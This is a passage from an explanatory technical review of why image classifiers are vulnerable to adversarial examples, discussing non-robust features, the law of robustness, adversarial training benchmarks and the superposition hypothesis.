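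Useful patterns would also explain why adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made for, because independently trained networks are likely to learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found support for this when they trained five architectures on the shifted-label images. Attacks on the original ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from the perturbations.

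On this account, networks have high gain because a faint pattern can influence the prediction only if the network amplifies it relative to stronger ones, and training rewards this amplification. Limiting gain would then protect the network partly by preventing it from using faint patterns. This would fit the finding that many networks with a small Lipschitz constant are less accurate on clean data.

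### Adversarial examples without useful patterns

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that an attack can also succeed without using predictive patterns. Nakkiran trained ten additional ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. He then searched for perturbations that made the target network predict the wrong class while the other ten still predicted the right one. This should steer the attack away from patterns that all the networks have learned. The attack fooled the target network about 99% of the time.

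He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The last two columns of the table give the new network's accuracy on normal test images, measured first against the correct labels and then against labels shifted to the next class. Accuracy on the shifted labels shows whether the network learned from the visible content.

| Perturbation | Attack also fools a fresh network | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
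|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, 8/255 per pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean length 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, Euclidean length 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the correct labels from Nakkiran's perturbations, and these perturbations rarely fooled other networks, so they evidently depend on quirks of a single trained network. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed every adversarial example comes from useful patterns. They also noted that the new examples fit their account of transfer, because perturbations without shared patterns should not fool other networks.

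The two findings are compatible, but Nakkiran's implies that the data can't fully explain the vulnerability. If an attacker can avoid the shared patterns and still succeed, the trained network must also have high gain in directions of little use for prediction. The way perturbations propagate through its particular weights could partly explain this.

Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust patterns in any reasonable sense. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But when he trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

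Nakkiran argues that fitting the wrong labels requires a large Lipschitz constant, but that isn't strictly true here. Two images of the same colour typically lie about 4.5 apart because of the pixel noise, so a function could score one +1 and the other −1 with a Lipschitz constant below 0.5. The wrong labels force a network to be this fragile only if it also lacks the capacity to fit them smoothly, or if training fails to find the smooth solution.

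### Capacity and the law of robustness

How much capacity a smooth fit requires is the subject of a theorem. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d input values each and a model with p parameters. Under certain conditions, any model that fits noisy labels closely must have a Lipschitz constant L of order at least

√(nd/p).

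The full bound also contains logarithmic factors and the factor ε/σ, where σ² is the variance of the label noise and ε is how far the average squared training error lies below σ².

The proof bounds the probability that a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data, fits n random labels of +1 and −1. The isoperimetry in the title is a condition on the inputs, which holds for high-dimensional Gaussians and spheres, for example. It implies that a function with a small L takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs. The function therefore can't be near +1 for many inputs and near −1 for many others, and the probability that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For one of them to be likely to fit, p must be at least about nd/L²,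 which rearranges to the bound on L.

For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072. With ten million parameters, nd/p is about 15.4 and its square root is about 3.9, before constants and for inputs scaled to a length of about 1. Reducing the ratio to 1 would take 154 million parameters. Fitting the labels with no limit on L needs only about n parameters, so a smooth fit needs d times as many. Bubeck and Sellke show that the bound is nearly the best possible, because a sum of n smooth bumps, one centred on each training example, can fit typical spherical data with a moderate L using n(d + 1) parameters.

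The theorem requires noise in the labels, because without it a small model might fit them perfectly with a smooth function. Even with noise, the bound applies only once the model has started to fit the noise, so stopping training earlier can avoid it, as in Nakkiran's task. The theorem also assumes that the weights are not extremely large, and it concerns squared error, so shrinking all of a model's scores does not avoid the bound.

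*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) states a version with explicit constants, which requires nε² to be at least 4,096 ln(16/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For 99% confidence, this minimum is about 30,000, so with the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, ε would have to be at least 0.78. But ε cannot exceed the noise variance, which is only 0.36 when 10% of labels of ±1 are flipped. This version therefore does not apply to CIFAR-10 with a realistic amount of label noise, and the figure of 3.9 is only a rough guide.

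Bubeck and Sellke also apply the law to ImageNet, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so d should be an effective dimension smaller than the number of pixel values. They assume it is about a hundredth of that number and conclude that robust ImageNet models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. However, they also cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension. With 14 million images, that would give only 560 million parameters, which is within the range of the robustly trained networks of the time.

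Later papers have worked on the conditions of Bubeck and Sellke's result. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) addresses the restriction on the inputs, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case they left open. *Four Extensions* covers models with several outputs, which are closer to a classifier with ten scores.

The law is compatible with propagation stability. A small L is still the goal, but a network may fail to reach it because it has too few parameters for the noise it has fitted. In the law, depth and the arrangement of the layers matter only through the number of parameters. Even when the bound applies, it shows only that the gain is large somewhere, possibly far from any test image.

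### Adversarial training on a fixed architecture

Adversarial training tests these explanations more directly, because it can change a network's robustness without changing its architecture. In the first table of this section, it raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 0.0% to 70.90% against perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.5, while clean accuracy fell from 95.25% to 90.83%. The architecture therefore allowed a more robust network than ordinary training produced.

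This refutes the strong claim that a network needs specially designed layers to be robust. The weaker claim that robust networks propagate perturbations stably could still be true, since training could make them do so. Zhang and colleagues' measurements on VGG-16 support the weaker claim, because PGD changed the later layers' features much less after adversarial training.

*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), by contrast, found that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant rose during adversarial training. It rose much faster when the network trained on hard images than on easy ones. This resembles the law of robustness, because hard examples take more capacity to fit. But an upper bound can rise while the actual gain near the images falls, and the margin may grow along with the Lipschitz constant. Settling how adversarial training works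 would require measuring the local gain and the margin on the same images throughout training.

Accuracy under attack has improved a great deal since Kang and colleagues used a TRADES network with 53.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analyses 186 adversarially trained models, published up to 2024, from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in his analysis has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different model first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, so the exact order at the top is uncertain. Both models are very large residual networks of the same type.

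The usual perturbation limit for ImageNet is 4/255. The 30 models that Bunzel examined average 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under AutoAttack. His chart captions give 64% as the highest robust accuracy, but this figure may be wrong, because they give the same maximum for CIFAR-10, where his text reports 75.28%. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, the leading ImageNet model is a Swin-L, a large image transformer, so high robust accuracy is not confined to convolutional residual networks.

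Bunzel's main concern is the loss of clean accuracy. Where he could find an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture, the adversarially trained version was less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts such a loss, because a robust network has to give up patterns that help it classify clean images. The loss could also follow from the law of robustness, because a network of limited size may be unable to fit the same labels with a smaller gain. These averages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

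### Storing more concepts than dimensions

The newest of these explanations also concerns capacity, but within a single layer. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents each concept, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of a layer's features. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one concept slightly activates others whose directions overlap with its own. This is called interference. On ordinary inputs only a few concepts are active at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can slightly activate many concepts chosen so that their interference adds up.

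Linear algebra shows how this produces gain. Suppose a layer stores k concepts as directions of length 1 in m dimensions, and the network reads each concept by projecting the features onto that concept's direction. The matrix that maps the concepts' true values to the values read out has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to k. At most m of them are non-zero, so the largest is at least k/m. With 100 concepts in 20 dimensions, some combination of changes to the true values therefore grows at least fivefold when read out. If the directions are evenly spread, a change of length 0.45 in the true values can shift the reading of one concept by 1, although that concept's true value changes by only 0.2. Without overlap, the same shift would take a change of length 1.

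Superposition offers an explanation for large gain, and it comes closer than the other explanations to describing propagation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that the effect compounds, because concepts falsely activated in one layer can interfere with others in the next.

Experiments on small networks that compress 100 inputs into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. When inputs are active less often, such a network stores more of them, which increases superposition. Vulnerability mostly rose with superposition, but it dipped when the network stored inputs in pairs of opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. It also made many networks more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition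 can't be the only factor.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in real image classifiers, so they trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks with different degrees of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's features by combining a few directions from a large learned set. The reconstructions were better for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. This measure is indirect, because features could become easier to reconstruct for other reasons. In the last ResNet stage, PGD raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351, as the hypothesis predicts, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

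Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a linear network and a task whose true answer they could recompute after every perturbation. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the prediction but not the true answer. PGD perturbations closely matched the best direction predicted from the overlaps between features (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97), but any good gradient attack on a linear network has to find that direction. It is more informative that none of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the hidden layer had as many dimensions as classes. Robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes without adding dimensions.

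Networks with similar overlaps were also vulnerable to the same attacks. Strong correlations in the training data forced networks with different starting weights into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5% when the data were uncorrelated.

They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. From the overlaps between the classes' directions, they predicted how an attack from one class to another would change the scores of the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, the predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. This shows that overlap affects how an attack changes the other classes' scores, but not that it determines how small a successful perturbation can be.

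Ordinary classifiers have hundreds of dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so the classes' directions need not overlap, yet these networks are easy to attack. Stevinson and colleagues answer that weight decay can compress the features into far fewer dimensions. With the strongest weight decay they tried, six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance and the correlation was 0.79, while with the weakest, it took 29 dimensions and the correlation was 0.14. Overlap between classes therefore explains little about attacks on the less compressed networks, although concepts in earlier layers may still overlap. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary.

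*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports the most serious counterevidence. It also uses sparse autoencoders, but it measures how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the learned directions. If pᵢ is the share of the total activity in direction i, the effective number of concepts is e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. For example, eight equally active directions count as eight concepts, or two per neuron in a layer with four neurons.

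If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce this number. Bereska and colleagues found that it did for difficult tasks or small networks, but that on simple tasks with ample capacity the number could rise while robustness improved. They observed both patterns across several architectures, including ResNet-18, and three image datasets. This conflicts with the simple form of the hypothesis, though the two studies of real networks use different, indirect measures of superposition. Robustness could still depend on which concepts overlap, as Gorton and Lewis already suspected from their small networks. Testing this narrower hypothesis in an image classifier would require changing particular overlaps while keeping the network's accuracy and other features the same, which no one yet knows how to do.
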